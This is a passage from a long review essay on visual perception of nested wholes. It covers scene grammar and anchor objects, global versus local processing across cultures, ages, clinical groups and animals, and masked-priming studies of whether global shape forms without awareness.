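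The effect may also come from associations between things that occur together, rather than from one thing containing another. Davenport (2007) later put two objects in each picture and found that people named them more accurately when they came from the same setting, whether or not they suited the background. Neither object contained the other, but association would explain this result as well as the effect of the setting.

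Effects of arrangement are harder to explain by association alone. Biederman found in 1972 that people recognize an object less well in a randomly jumbled scene than in a coherent one. Jumbling changes only where things are, not which things are in the picture. But it disrupts the whole layout at once, so the result doesn't show which relations matter, or whether any of them is between a whole and its parts.

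### The grammar of a room

A zebra on a plain involves only two levels, the place and the object. Melissa Võ and her colleagues have proposed another level in between. They use the term "scene grammar" for the rules about which objects occur in a scene and where, and they divide a scene into "phrases", or clusters of objects that people use together. A bathroom might have a sink phrase, a shower phrase and a toilet phrase. Each phrase has an anchor object, which is usually large and hard to move, such as the sink. The anchor lets people predict which smaller objects will be nearby and where, such as soap on the sink and a mirror above it.

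Anchors help people find things. In a virtual reality experiment by Võ's group, people searched for small objects in rooms where grey blocks had replaced the anchors. Their eye and body movements were less efficient than in rooms with real anchors.

Turini and Võ (2022), in *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations*, tested whether people's ideas of objects follow the same hierarchy. They chose 45 household objects from five kinds of room, with three phrases per room and an anchor and two smaller objects per phrase. On each trial, a person saw three objects and picked the odd one out, without being told what should count as similar. They divided the 14,190 possible sets of three among 43 people. Another 43 people did the same task with the objects' names instead of pictures.

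When someone rejects one object, the other two count as similar. Turini and Võ used these choices to estimate the effect of each level:

| What two objects had in common | Coefficient | Approximate change in the odds of counting as similar |
|---|---|---|
| The same room | 1.078 | 2.9 times |
| The same phrase, for objects in the same room | 0.270 | 1.3 times |
| The same status (both anchors or both smaller objects) | 0.245 | 1.3 times |

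The effect of the room is large. The effect of the phrase, the new level in the theory, is much smaller and less certain, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.02 to about 1.7. These estimates adjust for visual similarity, as measured by an image-recognition network, and for similarity in how people use the objects' names in text.

The effect of status is weak evidence for a hierarchy of wholes. A sink and a bed are both anchors, but neither contains the other. They are also both large and hard to move, which may be why people found them similar.

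Turini and Võ also derived a hierarchy from 3,499 labelled photographs. A computer program grouped nearby objects into clusters and treated the largest object in each as the anchor. People's judgements depended on how often two objects appeared in the same photograph and, slightly, on how often they appeared in the same cluster, but not on how often one object was the other's anchor (coefficient 0.005). This last measure is the closest of the three to the relation between a toothbrush and its own sink, so the result counts against the lowest step of the hierarchy. However, the largest object in a cluster is only a rough guide to the anchor.

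Even the successful predictions don't require a nested representation. Suppose people store only how closely each pair of objects is associated. They would link toothbrush strongly with toothpaste, less strongly with towel and hardly at all with frying pan. Their choices would then look as if they had sorted the objects into phrases and rooms, even if they didn't represent any phrase or room as a whole. The measures of co-occurrence should remove some of the effect of these associations, but they come from a few thousand photographs and can only approximate what a person has learned from years of using kitchens and bathrooms.

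The experiment is also better evidence about knowledge than about perception. People saw isolated objects on a white background, or just words, and had unlimited time to answer. The phrase effect did not differ reliably between pictures and words. Turini and Võ therefore place the hierarchy in semantic memory, the store of general knowledge that people use when they see an object or read its name. Someone can read the word "toothbrush" without experiencing a bathroom with a sink in it. Turini and Võ also expect less of a hierarchy outdoors, where people have not arranged things for their own use, so the theory may not extend to Metzinger's landscape.

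### Testing the middle level

More recent studies have returned to the role of objects in scene understanding. Müller Karoza, Wiesmann and Võ (2025), in *The role of anchor objects in scene function understanding*, removed one object from each picture of a room and asked whether an action suited the room. For "sleeping" in a bedroom, the missing object could be the bed, an unrelated anchor such as the wardrobe, or something less important such as a bookshelf. People made more mistakes and took longer when the relevant anchor was missing, averaging 312 ms, compared with 285 ms for an unrelated anchor and 288 ms for another object.

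In a second experiment, people saw a room and then decided whether a string of letters was a real word. They recognized action words more slowly when the relevant anchor was missing from the room (980 ms, against 938 and 946 ms). People did not recognize "sleeping" reliably faster after seeing a bedroom without a bed than after seeing a room of the wrong kind (1,009 ms).

These results count against the idea that people understand what a room is for only from the room as a whole. They are weaker evidence that phrases exist. If people simply associate beds with sleeping, removing the bed will slow them down even if they don't see it as the centre of a cluster. Removing an unrelated anchor made no measurable difference, although it should break up another phrase in the same room.

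Belonging to an anchor is also hard to separate from being close to it. *Spatial proximity and scene grammar* (2026) tests memory for object locations with a design that can separate the two. Objects that belong with a stove appear either on the stove or in the fridge, and their distance from the anchor varies independently.

In *Planning to be incremental* (2025), participants freely described photographs that contained no people or animals, and their descriptions grouped objects into meaningful clusters. These clusters may reflect how the speakers saw the scene. But speakers have to mention things in some order, and the study's hypothesis was that clusters let them plan the next stretch of speech while producing the current one. If so, the grouping could come from how people organize speech rather than how they see the scene.

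*Dynamic context–based updating of object representations in the visual cortex* (2026) reports that people represent how an object relates to its scene well enough to make predictions about the object when the viewpoint changes. Simple association does not capture this relation. A hierarchy would make such predictions easy. In computer graphics, for example, a program can link a room to its furniture and the furniture to its parts, so that turning the room turns everything in it. The study leaves open whether people use such a hierarchy or a "flat" link between scene and object. Researchers could test this by moving an intermediate object, such as a tray, and checking whether people automatically update their representations of the cup on the tray and the cup's handle.

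### How much a glance contains

A hierarchy in memory could shape what people expect without being part of what they experience at any one moment. Whether it could be part of that experience depends partly on how much people experience in a glance. On the rich view, they experience a detailed scene, most of which they forget or never report. On the sparse view, they experience a summary of the place and a few attended objects, and they have the impression of detail everywhere because they can look again.

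Fei-Fei and colleagues provide evidence for the rich view. They showed 22 students 90 photographs of everyday scenes, for between 27 and 500 ms each, and asked them to type everything they had seen. Five other people scored the 1,980 descriptions against a list of 105 attributes. With the shortest exposures, people tended to report shapes and shading. With longer ones, they reported objects and places, and neither clearly came before the other. Fei-Fei and colleagues concluded that people perceive a good deal about both objects and places in a single glance. They regard the descriptions as a lower bound on what people saw, because short-term memory is limited and people tend to describe things more abstractly than they see them.

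The descriptions often mention places and objects together, but this is poor evidence that people experienced the places as containing the objects. The instructions included a sample answer that began with "City scene" and went on to a building, people and trees, so participants may have copied its structure. The scoring list was also a hierarchy, but it was organized by category, with "building" under "manmade" and not under "street".

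In a further experiment, Davenport and Potter asked people to name both the object and the setting after an 80 ms glance. Accuracy for objects hardly changed, at 77%, but accuracy for settings fell from 62% to 46%. People typed the setting first about half the time, so forgetting it while typing the object does not explain the drop. The result suggests that the two levels compete for attention, even in pictures with only one prominent object.

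The relevant figure for nesting is the percentage of pictures for which people named both levels correctly. Davenport and Potter do not give it, but their averages imply that it was between 23% and 46%. So after a glance of this length, people usually could not report even two levels of the same scene. A supporter of the rich view could reply that they experienced both and lost one before they could type it. The experiment can't rule this out, because it measures only what people remember long enough to report. The supporter could give the same reply about change blindness, in which people fail to notice a change to a large region of a picture. They may have seen the region before and after the change without comparing the two.

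On the rich view, one experience can include many levels, down to the knobs on the stove, but these levels need not be nested. On the sparse view, a person experiences only a limited number of wholes at a time, but they can still be nested if attention can follow a single chain from the kitchen through the stove to one knob. The sink and everything on it would then be absent from the experience, or present only as part of the general impression of a kitchen.

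On the sparse view, expectation may also supply some of the lower levels that people report. Biederman's participants sometimes said they had seen a sofa in a living room that didn't have one. Davenport and Potter's participants sometimes made the reverse mistake, naming the setting where an out-of-place object usually belongs. They did so on 6 of 168 trials when they had to name only the setting, and on 12 of 168 when they had to name both the setting and the object. People could likewise report "a kitchen with a stove" correctly after glimpsing only one level and inferring the other from what they know.

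## Who shows the global advantage, and who does not

Navon based his hypothesis on experiments with undergraduates at one university in California. Caparos, Linnell and Blanchette point out in *The local perceptual bias of a non-remote and educated population* that he implied it was true of everyone. If seeing nested wholes required seeing a whole first, people who favour the small shapes should have trouble seeing a large H as made of small S's. Comparisons between cultures, age groups, clinical groups and species provide some evidence on whether they do.

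### People who prefer the small shapes

The Himba are semi-nomadic herders in northern Namibia. Davidoff, Fonteneau and Fagot (2008), in *Local and global processing*, showed 36 Himba adults a compound figure with two others below it, and asked which of the two looked more like it. For example, the first figure might be a large square made of small circles, and the options a large square made of small crosses and a large cross made of small circles. The Himba chose the option with the same large shape on 23% of trials, while 17 students in London chose it on 86%. Both groups matched the large shape more often when the figures had more elements, but the Himba still usually matched the small shapes.

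This task has no correct answer, so it measures preference. To check that the Himba understood the question, Davidoff and colleagues gave another 16 adults a version in which one option matched at one level and the other matched at neither. They chose the matching figure on 72% of trials when it shared the large shape and 77% when it shared the small ones, not a statistically significant difference. Guessing would give 50%, so they could evidently use either level. However, each trial required only one level, so participants did not have to represent the small shapes as making up the large one.

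*Do Local and Global Perceptual Biases Tell Us Anything About Local and Global Selective Attention?* reports a stricter comparison, in which Himba and British observers had to respond to one level and ignore the other. The Himba did better than the British at both levels. This suggests that their preference for small shapes does not come from difficulty attending to large ones, because the small shapes should then have distracted them when they were responding to the large shape. De Fockert, Caparos and colleagues (2011), in *Reduced Distractibility in a Remote Culture*, propose that the Himba's local preference comes from unusually selective attention, which would explain why people who usually choose the small shapes are also good at picking out the large one.

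Living in a town weakens the preference. In a study from 2012 that Spray (2018) describes, Himba who had visited a local town more often made more global matches, and those who had moved there made more still. Caparos and colleagues later tested 261 Rwandans, who could all read and had been to school. They compared the results with those from 2012:

| Group | Global matches |
|---|---|
| Himba in traditional settlements | 15% |
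| Himba living in a town | 33% |
| Rwandans in villages | 15% |
| Rwandans in small towns | 34% |
| Rwandans in the capital, Kigali | 29% |
| British adults | 78% |

Rwandans who had attended secondary school made more global matches than those who had not (30% versus 16%), but reading ability had no reliable effect. Together, schooling, reading and place of residence explained only about 6% of the variation between people, so it is still unclear why people in Kigali answer so differently from people in London. Caparos and colleagues conclude that a local preference is more common than psychologists had thought, and that a global one may not be universal.

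### Children and clinical groups

Whether young children favour the large or the small shapes depends on the task. In a similarity task like the one the Himba did, three-year-olds relied mainly on the small shapes, and a preference for the large ones appeared at about five (*Children's spatial analysis of hierarchical patterns*). *Developmental changes in the processing of hierarchical shapes continue into adolescence* (Mondloch, Geldart and colleagues, 2003) used brief displays and questions with correct answers, and found a stronger global advantage in children than in adults.

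Participants, 24 in each age group, saw two compound figures in quick succession, for 150 ms each, and judged whether the large shapes, or the small ones, were the same. Adults were about equally accurate at both levels, though faster with the large shapes. Children aged six and ten made more mistakes with the small shapes, and the six-year-olds did no better than chance. In a harder version with 50 ms displays, ten-year-olds were right on 92% of trials with the large shapes and 87% with the small ones, while fourteen-year-olds performed like adults.

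Mondloch and colleagues analysed only the trials on which the two levels called for different answers, so the six-year-olds may have seen the small shapes but been unable to ignore the large ones. The researchers themselves suggest that children are worse at ignoring distractions.

Infants of three or four months can tell the levels apart. In studies that Mondloch and colleagues review, infants needed less time with a figure to notice a change in its large shape than in its small ones. But after longer familiarization, infants who tended to look at things for a long time looked more at a figure with new small shapes than at one with a new large shape. So an infant can process the large shape sooner and later pay more attention to the small ones. Looking times show that infants can tell the figures apart, but not whether they experience one shape as part of another.

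Copying a figure is more informative, because a correct copy has to contain the small shapes in the right arrangement. According to the same review, children as young as four can copy both levels. This isn't conclusive, because a child could put each small shape where it belongs without noticing what they form together. Patients with damage to the right side of the brain, however, drew the small letters accurately without arranging them into the large letter. Patients with damage to the left side drew the large letter but tended to leave out the small ones. These patients may have had trouble planning the drawing rather than seeing the figure. If the trouble was in seeing, they have lost part of what nested perception requires, which is much more serious than preferring one level.

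Autism is the best-known clinical case. In 1989, the psychologist Uta Frith proposed the influential theory that autistic people attend to details because they have difficulty combining them into coherent wholes. Chamberlain, Van der Hallen and colleagues, in *Local-global processing bias is not a unitary individual difference in visual processing*, describe the results of reviews and meta-analyses as mixed. They cite a 2015 meta-analysis as evidence that autistic people respond more slowly to global structure, and a 2014 one as evidence that they perform better on lower-level visual tasks. Slower access to the whole would not mean that autistic people see only parts.

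Hung, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Global Precedence Persists in Dyslexia*, tested Mandarin-speaking 12- to 17-year-olds with and without dyslexia, and adults who could not read Chinese. Participants judged whether two figures matched at the global or the local level. All three groups were more accurate at the global level, both with geometric shapes and with figures built from Chinese characters. Earlier research had suggested that people with dyslexia perceive the local level before the global one. The teenagers with dyslexia did worse than those without it at the local level, especially with characters. These results are provisional because their conference abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects.

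If this is right, dyslexia could affect nesting at a lower level than the one most researchers discuss. Many Chinese characters are made of components, which are made of strokes. Someone who sees the large shape easily but has trouble with the characters might also have trouble seeing how each character is put together. The experiment didn't test this, because participants were asked about only two levels.

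### Animals

Spray notes that researchers once thought a global bias distinguished human vision from that of nearly all other animals. Joël Fagot and Christine Deruelle reported a strong local bias in baboons in 1997, although Davidoff and colleagues add that baboons may not process faces the same way. Palumbo (2018) compared capuchin monkeys with people on matching a figure to a sample, and found a global advantage in people and a strong local advantage in the monkeys.

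The monkeys' local advantage persisted when they had to group separate elements to see the local shapes as well as the global ones. A general weakness in grouping would have made both levels harder, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

In 2015, Aurore Avarguès-Weber and colleagues found that honeybees preferred the global level, and that training could reverse the preference. An animal's preference may therefore reflect what it has recently learned to use. It is also a poor guide to experience. If a global preference were a sign of nested experience, honeybees but not capuchins would have nested experience, which is hard to believe.

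These experiments show that some animals can discriminate compound figures at one level or the other. A device with separate detectors for coarse and fine shapes could do the same, and could learn to rely on either detector. People can at least say that the S's make up the H, but an animal would have to show in some other way that it represents that relation. For example, an experimenter could reward it for choosing an H made of S's over an S made of H's, then test it with new shapes. Even if the animal succeeded, a separate argument would be needed to show that it had any experience of the figures.

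### Whether the tasks measure the same thing

Chamberlain and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately students found shapes hidden in complex drawings and how much the large letter in a compound figure slowed their responses to the small ones. Among the 94 students who took two hidden-shape tests and a compound-letter test, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.01. Scores on the two hidden-shape tests were closely related to each other (a correlation of 0.62 for accuracy among the 216 students who took both). Comparisons between groups often assume that each person has a general tendency to see wholes or details. If so, students who were better at finding hidden shapes, which requires attention to detail, should have been less affected by the large letter.

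This looks like strong evidence against a general tendency, but the measure of interference was very unreliable. Reliability is how well a measure agrees with itself, for instance when researchers compare one half of a person's trials with the other half. It limits how strongly two measures can be expected to correlate:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

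Students' overall response times to the small letters had a reliability of 0.97, but their interference scores had a reliability of −0.07, which is effectively zero. The interference score is the difference between two response times, and the subtraction removes most of what is stable about a person and leaves mainly noise. Any correlation between such a score and another measure would therefore be due to chance.

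Other studies had similar results, however. Chamberlain and colleagues describe one in which 90 people took a large set of global-local tasks, and the results from different tasks had little in common. In another, 60 people took three tasks, and a person's global bias on one did not predict their bias on another, although two of the tasks gave fairly stable results when people repeated them.

*Who's got the global advantage?* (Gerlach and Poirel, 2020) provides the clearest evidence because its scores were more reliable. Gerlach and Poirel tested 337 right-handed students with large H's and S's made of small ones, and divided each difference in response time by how much that person's times varied. This raised the reliability of the interference score from 0.30 to 0.69. The average global advantage was 0.58 standard deviations and the average global interference was 0.59, but the correlation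 between them was only 0.03, so students with a large global advantage were no more likely than others to have trouble ignoring the large letter. The scores were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.75, so noise is not a good explanation for this result.

Many studies combine advantage and interference by comparing the levels only on trials where the letters conflict. Navon's 187 ms difference, for example, included both effects. Gerlach and Poirel also calculated this combined score and found that advantage and interference in both directions explained 92% of its variation. Two groups could therefore differ on it because one sees the large shape sooner or because one is worse at ignoring it. Mondloch and colleagues analysed only conflicting trials, so their results for children have this problem.

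Gerlach and Poirel also counted how many students had each effect, including only effects of at least 0.2 standard deviations. By that standard, 17% had no global advantage. These were ordinary psychology students, and there is no reason to think they couldn't see an H made of S's.

### Bias, capacity and flatter experience

A person with a bias towards one level tends to use it, notice it or respond to it faster. The evidence from the Himba shows that even a strong bias need not reduce the ability to use the other level. Nesting requires the capacity to represent both levels, and the relation between them, when needed. So the lack of a global advantage in a person or an animal is not evidence that they lack nested wholes.

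One could object that a person might be able to find the large square when asked, yet ordinarily experience only a collection of circles. Their everyday experience would then have fewer levels than that of someone who sees the square and the circles together, and tests that direct people's attention to the square would not reveal the difference.

Cultures seem to differ in how things look to people, not only in which figure people call more similar, and this makes the objection harder to dismiss. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* compares people in the UK and US with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages, using several visual illusions. The groups differed even in amodal completion, which is seeing a partly hidden shape as continuing behind whatever covers it. Linnell, Bremner and colleagues (2018) found that traditional Himba also differed from Westerners and town-dwelling Himba in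 how light or dark surfaces looked to them. If some people complete hidden shapes less readily, they may experience fewer wholes in certain pictures.

But people who see fewer wholes in one picture don't necessarily see fewer in general. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* reports that rural Namibians often didn't see things that were obvious to people in the UK and US, and that the reverse was also true. One example is the Coffer illusion, a picture in which people can see rectangles or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of participants in the UK and US saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first. Both groups organized the picture into shapes, so neither way of seeing it is obviously less nested.

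Faces provide a more direct test, since a face is a whole whose parts are also wholes. Davidoff and colleagues showed pairs of photographs to the same 36 Himba and to 24 Westerners. In each pair, one face was normal and the other had its eyes and mouth turned upside down. The altered face looks grotesque when it is upright and nearly normal when the whole photograph is upside down. With upright photographs, the two groups picked the normal face about equally well, with an overall accuracy of 97.5%. With upside-down photographs, accuracy fell to 77% for the Westerners and to 48%, no better than chance, for the Himba. If the Himba had judged each feature by itself, turning the photographs over should have affected them less. The result suggests that they relate the features of an upright face to one another, even though they prefer the small shapes in compound figures. It isn't conclusive,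 because an upside-down mouth may look strange by itself.

A global bias can also remove a level from experience. Most of the people who saw Navon's figures while listening for spoken letters missed the small letters, so their experience may have lacked the lower level, just as someone with a strong local bias may sometimes not experience the upper one. To find out how often either happens, researchers could let people from different cultures look freely at a compound figure, then remove it and ask them to describe it, without having mentioned levels. A description such as "a square made of circles" would be evidence that the person had noticed both levels. If people mentioned only the circles, a follow-up question about their arrangement could show whether they had also registered the square.

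## Does the whole form without awareness?

A person who describes a compound figure only as "circles" may still have registered the large square without experiencing it. If the visual system can form a large shape without the viewer experiencing it, then a delay or a quick match can show that the shape was registered but not that it was experienced. The same behaviour is much better evidence of experience if the large shape forms only when people are aware of the figure.

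### Hiding a figure from awareness

Psychologists usually test this with masked priming. They show a stimulus, the prime, for a few hundredths of a second, with meaningless patterns called masks just before and after it, so that people often fail to see it. A clearly visible target follows, and people respond to it as quickly as they can. If they respond faster when the target shares a property with the prime, their visual system must have registered that property. A compound figure used as the prime can match the target in its large shape or in its elements, so experimenters can test each level separately.

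Priming counts as unconscious only if people were unaware of the prime, which is hard to establish. A subjective measure of awareness asks people what they saw. An objective measure asks them to identify the prime, guessing if necessary, and they count as unaware only if they do no better than chance. The two measures can give different results. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes an 1884 experiment in which Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had people compare pressures on a finger. People did better than chance even when they reported no awareness of a difference, so their perception was unconscious by a subjective measure but conscious by an objective one.

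Both measures have faults. The psychologist Charles Eriksen argued in 1960 that a report may mainly reflect how cautious someone is, since a person who glimpsed something might still say "nothing". An objective test is less open to that problem, but it records only performance. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* (Prieto, Montoro and colleagues, 2025) repeats the objection that even a photodiode, a simple light sensor, would count as conscious if it could tell two stimuli apart. If experimenters give the objective test in a separate block, an average at chance can also hide a few people who saw the prime, or a few trials on which it was visible.

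### Unseen stars and seen diamonds

Sabary, Devyatko and Kimchi (2020), in *The role of visual awareness in processing of global structure*, measured awareness subjectively on every trial. Thirty-five students saw a mask of random lines for 100 ms, a prime for 40 ms, another mask for 60 ms, and then the target. The prime was either a large diamond made of twelve small stars or a large square made of twelve small triangles. After responding to the target, the students rated how clearly they had seen the prime, from 0 ("I saw nothing") to 3 ("I clearly saw a shape").

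In one block, the targets were a square and a diamond made of small circles, so only the large shape could match the prime. In the other block, they were large circles made of stars or triangles, so only the elements could match. The targets were smaller than the primes to prevent priming that depended on both falling on the same parts of the retina.

The students gave the prime a rating of 0 on 52% of trials. They seldom gave a 3, so Sabary and colleagues combined ratings of 2 and 3 as "seen". They then repeated the experiment with primes made of only four large stars or triangles, and analysed the results of 32 people. The priming effects were:

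| Prime | Level | Rated unseen | Rated seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve small elements | Large shape | None | 23 ms |
| Twelve small elements | Elements | 20 ms | None |
| Four large elements | Large shape | None | None |
| Four large elements | Elements | 25 ms | 52 ms |

"None" here means more than a failure to reach statistical significance. Sabary and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

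Bayes factor = probability of the results if there is no priming / probability of the results if there is priming

The Bayes factor favoring no priming was 3.4 for the unseen large shape made of twelve elements and 4.2 for the elements of the seen prime. For the large shape made of four elements, it was 4.7 when unseen and 4.2 when seen. By convention, values between 3 and 10 are moderate evidence, so none of these results is close to conclusive. If priming and no priming were equally likely beforehand, a Bayes factor of 3.4 raises the probability of no priming from 50% to 3.4/(3.4 + 1), or about 77%.

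Sabary and colleagues conclude that the visual system represents the elements without awareness, but that grouping them into a large shape can require awareness. The experiment with four elements supports only the claim about elements. In that experiment, the large shape produced no priming even when people saw the prime, so the lack of priming when they didn't see it isn't evidence that grouping requires awareness. The absence of priming in both cases fits Kimchi's earlier finding that a shape made of a few large elements takes much longer than 40 ms to emerge.

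The overall pattern with twelve elements is more convincing than either null result alone. If the "unseen" primes had been faintly seen, they should have produced a weaker version of the seen primes' effect, but they produced priming at the opposite level. However, primes rated 1 gave no reliable priming at either level, although one might expect these trials to fall somewhere in between.

The ratings are harder to trust. The students rated 56% of trials without a prime as 0 and 8% as 3, compared with 52% and 10% of trials with a prime. The ratings therefore depended only slightly on whether a prime was present, and many of the "seen" reports may have come from chance patterns in the masks. Such errors would normally reduce a difference between seen and unseen trials rather than create one, but they make it difficult to say what people experienced in either kind of trial.

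Another possible explanation, unrelated to awareness of the whole figure, is that the masks hid the large shape better than the elements. If people based their ratings on the large shape, they would have reported seeing nothing even when the elements were visible. Sabary and colleagues reply that the short lines in the masks resembled the elements more than the large shape, so they should have hidden the elements better. They add that the instructions asked about any shape, small or large, and that people rated the prime as unseen about equally often in the two blocks (53% and 51%).

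Results from Prieto and colleagues weaken the argument about the masks. They used the same kind of mask and also showed primes for 40 ms, and their masks hid the large shape far better than the elements. When people tried to identify the hidden prime, they were right about the elements 83% of the time and about the large shape 55% of the time, where chance was 50%. The elements were nearly three times as large as in Sabary's experiment, though, so the comparison is inconclusive.

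### A shape that doesn't survive a change of size

Schwarzkopf and Rees (2010), in *Interpreting local visual features as a global shape requires awareness*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Their primes stayed on the screen for 267 ms, but the contrast reversed at 120 Hz, so quickly that people saw nothing. Each prime had eight elements arranged as a square or a diamond. In one version, only the positions of the elements defined the shape. In the other, the elements were small striped patches placed where the outlines of the square and diamond cross, so only the tilt of the stripes defined the shape.

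A representation of the square as such should help with any later square, whatever it is made of. Seen primes helped in this way when the prime and target were the same size. Unseen primes, whether defined by position or by tilt, helped only with targets defined by position. The effect of the tilt primes could suggest a representation of abstract shape, but unseen primes had no effect when Schwarzkopf and Rees shrank the target to 62.5% of the prime's size.

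They suggest that an unseen patch makes the visual system more sensitive to nearby points along the direction of its stripes. Together, the patches would increase sensitivity along the square's outline without the visual system representing a square. In other priming studies, too, an effect that looks like a whole may come from a set of sensitized locations.

The main analyses of the first two experiments included only the seven of nine participants whom seen primes had helped across both kinds of target, although the results for all nine were similar. In the experiment with smaller targets, even seen primes defined by tilt no longer helped with targets defined by position. They still helped with targets defined by tilt, whereas unseen primes did not, so that comparison is the better evidence that awareness plays a role. Sabary and colleagues add that the result may apply only to sparse figures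 with a few very simple elements.

### Evidence for unseen wholes

Two earlier studies had found priming from large shapes that people apparently hadn't seen. Koivisto and Revonsuo (2004) hid compound letters by showing a competing image to the other eye. According to Sabary and colleagues, only the large letter sped up identification of the target, and only when people's attention was on the global level or biased towards it. The result may therefore reflect the effects of attention as much as processing without awareness.

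In 2017, Mikel Jimenez and colleagues used as primes large squares and diamonds made of disks with missing wedges, like the ones in Kanizsa's figure. The large shape produced priming when the mask appeared 53 ms after the prime began, but not at 27 ms. Both studies tested visibility in a separate block after the priming task. Sabary and colleagues object that some participants seem to have done better than chance on these tests, and that nobody checked whether the prime was visible on individual trials.

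Checking awareness on every trial may itself suppress priming. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2023), in *Masked priming under the Bayesian microscope*, compared an ordinary priming task with one in which people also judged the prime each time, and the extra judgements eliminated the priming. *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness* (2025) reports a similar result for emotional meaning. A hidden prime shown for 40 ms had its usual effect in an ordinary task, but none when people rated its visibility on every trial, which also made them respond much more slowly. Sabary's method may therefore have suppressed the effect it was meant to detect, though it can't have suppressed all priming, because the unseen elements still had an effect.

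In the task without judgements, the 2023 study found strong evidence that large shapes do cause unconscious priming when the mask comes more than 50 ms after the start of the prime. The conclusion depends on a statistical estimate of how much priming a completely unaware person would show:

priming = a + b × (accuracy in identifying the prime − 0.5)

A person who is guessing has an accuracy of 0.5, which makes the last term zero, so *a* is the priming that remains without awareness. The simple version of this method tends to overestimate *a*. Any test of accuracy contains some error, which makes the fitted line between accuracy and priming too flat. When most people do better than chance, the line is then too high at the point where awareness is zero. The 2023 study used a Bayesian version that corrects for this.

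This could reconcile the studies, since Sabary and colleagues used an interval of 40 ms and an unseen whole might need longer to form. But Prieto and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later tested intervals of 40 and 53 ms with the same correction and found no unconscious priming at either. They ran four experiments with 20 to 26 people each. Participants responded to the target and ignored the prime in one block, then tried to identify the prime in a later block.

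| Level that could match the target | Interval before the mask | Priming while ignoring the prime | Accuracy in identifying it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shape | 40 ms | 9 ms | 55% |
| Large shape | 53 ms | 6 ms | 59% |
| Elements | 40 ms | None | 83% |
| Elements | 53 ms | None | 79% |

The 9 ms effect was reliable, but the evidence for the 6 ms effect was weak. After the correction, however, the results were about four times as likely if a completely unaware person would show no priming from the large shape as if they would. The evidence against unconscious priming from the elements was even stronger. When people had to identify and rate the prime on every trial, their responses slowed from about 520 ms to 780 ms in the first experiment, and the priming from the large shape was no longer reliable. Priming from the elements now appeared, at about 30 ms, but not reliably on trials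 when people reported seeing nothing.

Prieto and colleagues also analysed the same experiments by estimating how well people could identify the prime as they became less likely to be aware of it. People could still tell the shapes apart at both levels when awareness was unlikely, so by this analysis both the large shape and the elements are processed unconsciously. The two analyses give different results largely because they define awareness differently. In the priming analysis, any ability to identify the prime counts as awareness, while in the other it counts as unconscious processing if the person reports having seen nothing.

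One result in the table shows that people could easily identify the elements when they tried, yet the same elements produced no priming when people ignored them. Priming can evidently be absent even for things that the visual system is able to process. The absence of priming from an unseen large shape is therefore weak evidence that the shape never formed.

### Clusters, corners and hidden edges

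Some kinds of grouping more clearly still occur under masking. In 2014, Montoro and colleagues masked grids of dots grouped into columns or rows by spacing or brightness, and the unseen grids still caused priming. This is clustering, which puts elements together and requires only a direction. Seeing a large diamond made of stars also requires shape formation. Sabary and colleagues propose that clustering can happen without awareness, but that shape formation seems to require it.

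Some shapes may form without awareness. In *Perceptual organization of line configurations*, Devyatko, Sabary and Kimchi (2019) made squares and diamonds out of four separate corners. These shapes caused priming whether or not people reported seeing them, though awareness seemed to strengthen the effect. In 2005, Bruno Breitmeyer and colleagues had found priming from unseen squares made of corners, but not from those made of four separate sides. Sabary and colleagues suggest that shapes form more easily when their contours line up, as the arms of neighbouring corners do, and that only more complex shape formation requires awareness.

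*Perceptual organization and visual awareness* reports a similar dependence on complexity for partly hidden shapes. Shapes shown without awareness primed a completed form if people normally saw only one, based on the smooth continuation of the edges, but primed neither form if people could see the shape continuing behind its cover in more than one way. Most attempts to show that illusory contours, such as the sides of Kanizsa's triangle, form without awareness have failed.

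The effect of an unseen prime also depends on how it is hidden. In continuous flash suppression, one eye sees a rapidly changing pattern, which keeps an image shown to the other eye out of awareness. Kimchi and colleagues found in 2018 that rows and columns of dots caused priming when masks hid them but not when flash suppression did. The same was true of the squares made of corners. Under flash suppression, they produced 86 ms of priming when people saw them but no reliable priming when they didn't. Flash suppression probably interrupts processing at an earlier stage than masking does. If so, "unseen" covers several conditions, and a whole can form in some of them but not in others.

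These differences affect what the results imply about nesting, because the wholes that form most readily without awareness, such as squares made of corners, have the parts that are least like wholes. The evidence is most divided for figures like an H made of S's, whose parts are shapes in their own right.

### Grouping without attention

People can also fail to notice a clearly visible pattern because they are attending to something else. In 1997, Cathleen Moore and Howard Egeth asked people which of two horizontal lines was longer, against a background of black and white dots. On some trials, dots of one colour were placed so that grouping them would produce slanted lines, which create a well-known illusion of length. People's judgements shifted as the illusion predicts, although they couldn't accurately report the pattern, so their visual systems must have grouped the dots by colour without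 attention. But people were asked about the pattern after the display had gone, and Moore and Egeth suggested that people may not store such patterns in memory. They could have experienced the slanted lines briefly and then forgotten them, as could the people who missed the small letters in Navon's experiment. So the study is good evidence that grouping can happen without attention, but much weaker evidence that it can happen without experience.

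### Reverse hierarchy theory

Shaul Hochstein and Merav Ahissar proposed in 2002 that vision and conscious vision run in opposite directions. On their reverse hierarchy theory:

1. Early visual areas of the brain register local details, such as the tilt of short lines, without awareness.
2. Higher areas quickly and automatically combine these details into global information, still without awareness.
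3. The global information becomes conscious first.
4. If the person needs the details, attention works back down the hierarchy and makes them conscious too.

The theory explains global advantage by proposing that people report the large shape first because they become aware of it first, even though the visual system has already processed the small ones. If this is right, the order in which things reach awareness is a poor guide to the order in which the visual system processed them.

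Ordinary compound letters cannot test this well, because a channel for coarse shapes could detect the large H without using the small letters. Campana, Rebollo and colleagues (2016), in *Conscious Vision Proceeds from Global to Local Content in Goal-Directed Tasks*, therefore designed textures whose global shape depends entirely on local elements. *Cumulative inhibition in neural networks* describes them as circular patches of short lines, in which a central rectangle of aligned lines stood out from lines at random angles. The rectangle was defined only by the orientations of the lines, but the experimenters could still vary its tilt and the tilt of its lines separately.

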